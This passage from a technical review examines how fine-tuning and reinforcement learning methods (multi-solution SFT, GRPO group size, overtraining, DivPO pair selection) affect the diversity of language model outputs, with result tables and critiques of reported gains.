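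*Reasoning Path Divergence* offers a better test, although it uses supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions rather than preference training. It compares 300 problems with one solution each to 100 problems with three. Its main result is an average gain of 2.8 points in pass@16 for the three-solution dataset. But that dataset contains problems and solutions chosen for their variety, while the 300 single-solution examples are random. A second dataset of 100 random problems with three random solutions each separates the two changes. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, in per cent:

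| Test | 300 × 1, random | 100 × 3, random | 100 × 3, chosen for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 14.2 | 9.2 | 14.2 |
| AIME 2024, pass@16 | 30.8 | 33.3 | 35.8 |
| MATH500 Level 5, pass@1 | 49.3 | 49.1 | 52.6 |
| MATH500 Level 5, pass@16 | 77.4 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| Olympiad problems, pass@1 | 42.4 | 40.1 | 41.9 |
| Olympiad problems, pass@16 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 68.1 |

With random selection, using three solutions per problem instead of one raised pass@16 by an average of 1.0 point and lowered pass@1 by 2.5. The largest changes are on AIME, which has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the same change raised both pass@16, by 1.4 points, and pass@1, by 2.8. Three solutions per problem probably help a little when the policy gets many attempts, but most of the reported gain comes from how the solutions are selected.

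Direct measures of diversity disagree on whether single solutions or three random ones are more varied. On problems that the trained Qwen3 model solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts, a measure based on self-BLEU (higher means more varied) was 35.3 for single solutions, 32.5 for three random ones and 38.2 for three chosen ones. The study's own measure uses a language model to summarize each solution as a few steps, then compares the meaning of the steps. It was slightly higher for three random solutions (15.6) than for single ones (15.2).

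Random solutions may add little because they often repeat the same method. The study examined about 1,600 problems with at least ten usable solutions each. For 58% of these problems, a language model judged that every solution followed essentially the same strategy.

### Narrowing during online training

In online reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, so a loss of diversity can feed on itself. A solution that is already common appears in more groups and receives more reinforcement, while a rare correct solution may not appear at all. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group provides a training signal but contains no example of a given rare solution. If the policy answers correctly with probability p and gives the rare correct solution with probability τ, the chance is

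$$(1-\tau)^K-(p-\tau)^K-(1-p)^K$$

For p = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, this probability is 45% at K = 2, 71% at K = 4, 66% at K = 8 and 19% at K = 32. The risk is greatest at intermediate sizes because very small groups often provide no signal and large ones usually include the rare solution. In their experiments, GRPO had a higher pass@1 at K = 8 than at K = 2 but a lower pass@256, on both a mathematics exam and an instruction-following test.

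The formula, however, describes a single group. With 512 total rollouts, the expected number of groups that provide a signal but miss the rare solution falls from 115 at K = 2 to 42 at K = 8 and 3 at K = 32. At a fixed number of rollouts, the formula therefore favors large groups and does not by itself explain why K = 2 would preserve diversity. Cheng and colleagues' results at equal compute also suggest that large groups help. On hard problems, they mainly raised the share of problems with at least one right answer in four attempts.

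Changing the update rule can help even when K stays the same. Plyusov and colleagues reduce the weight of groups in which most answers are correct. At K = 8, this raised the average pass@256 of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics from 64.1 to 70.3, with no extra rollouts. *SALT* (2026) varied the group size from 2 to 256 at a fixed rollout budget and found diminishing returns for GRPO and DAPO, while its own method, which adds an exploration component to the update, kept improving as groups grew. *SALT* attributes this partly to greater diversity, so the usual update rules may fail to use some of the variety in a large group.

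Repeated passes over the same prompts also narrow a model's outputs. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 passes with eight rollouts per problem. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two other test sets barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems for which at least seven of the eight rollouts were correct grew from 16% to 64%.

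Chen and colleagues argue that most of these updates could not have improved pass@256. If one rollout in eight is correct, the estimated success rate p is 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost 100%. Their argument is somewhat overstated, because the one correct rollout may have been a lucky success on a much harder problem. If the true p is 0.01, for instance, pass@256 is 92%, which leaves some room for improvement. But the policy gains little from further practice on problems it usually solves.

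More prompts might delay this decline. With four times as many problems, the same number of updates would make five passes through the data instead of twenty. Chen and colleagues did not test this, and other evidence suggests that adding prompts would not fully solve the problem. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the number of different answers even on questions the policy had not yet solved, apparently because training on solved questions narrowed the answers to unsolved ones. Shen and colleagues, who had at least a million prompts, also saw the entropy of the policy's answers fall continuously during training.

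### Choosing answers that are good and unusual

A developer can also use a large candidate pool to increase diversity. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss and change only how they choose the pairs. For each prompt, their method (DivPO) works as follows:

1. The policy generates K answers, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers close to the highest score form the chosen set, and answers close to the lowest form the rejected set. A setting ρ defines "close" as a percentage of the range between the two scores.
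3. The most unusual answer in the chosen set becomes the chosen answer, and the least unusual one in the rejected set becomes the rejected answer.

An answer counts as unusual if the policy gives it a low probability, its words are rare in the pool, or a language model rates it as different. At ρ = 0, the method pairs the best answer with the worst.

One experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a single prompt, which asks for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. The original model generated the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Diversity was measured as the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. With new answers sampled during training, diversity was 8.5% after DPO and 54.1% after DivPO, more than six times as high. The phrase "45.6% more diverse" in the paper's abstract refers to the difference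 in percentage points.

The original model's 24.1% is harder to compare with these figures because fewer than half of its 10,000 outputs were valid, and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. DPO on a fixed set of answers scored 20.4% with nearly all outputs valid, so its apparent loss of diversity may come from having more valid outputs. The fall to 8.5% is too large for sample size to explain, since the model with that score produced fewer distinct values than the original from twice as many valid outputs.

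A second experiment used 5,000 story titles with 100 answers per title, each a list of five keywords for the story. Lanchantin and colleagues then had the original model write a one-paragraph story from each list the trained models produced, with 16 stories per title.

| Source of the keywords | Distinct words in the stories | Average reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO, best against worst | 708 | 0.164 |
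| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

DPO improved the reward score but reduced the variety of words. DivPO at ρ = 30% produced more variety than the original model at nearly the same score, and higher values of ρ lowered the score further. DPO and DivPO used the same prompts and pool size, so the selection rule explains the difference. Distinct words are an imperfect measure of distinct stories, as the Olmo 3 results show. A reward model may also judge unusual answers less accurately than typical ones.

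The experiments do not vary K, but the rule probably needs a fairly large pool of answers. If scores are normally distributed and ρ is 30%, the chosen set contains about 16 answers at K = 100 but only one or two at K = 5. At K = 5, the most unusual good answer would therefore often be the highest-scoring one, which ordinary DPO would also pick.
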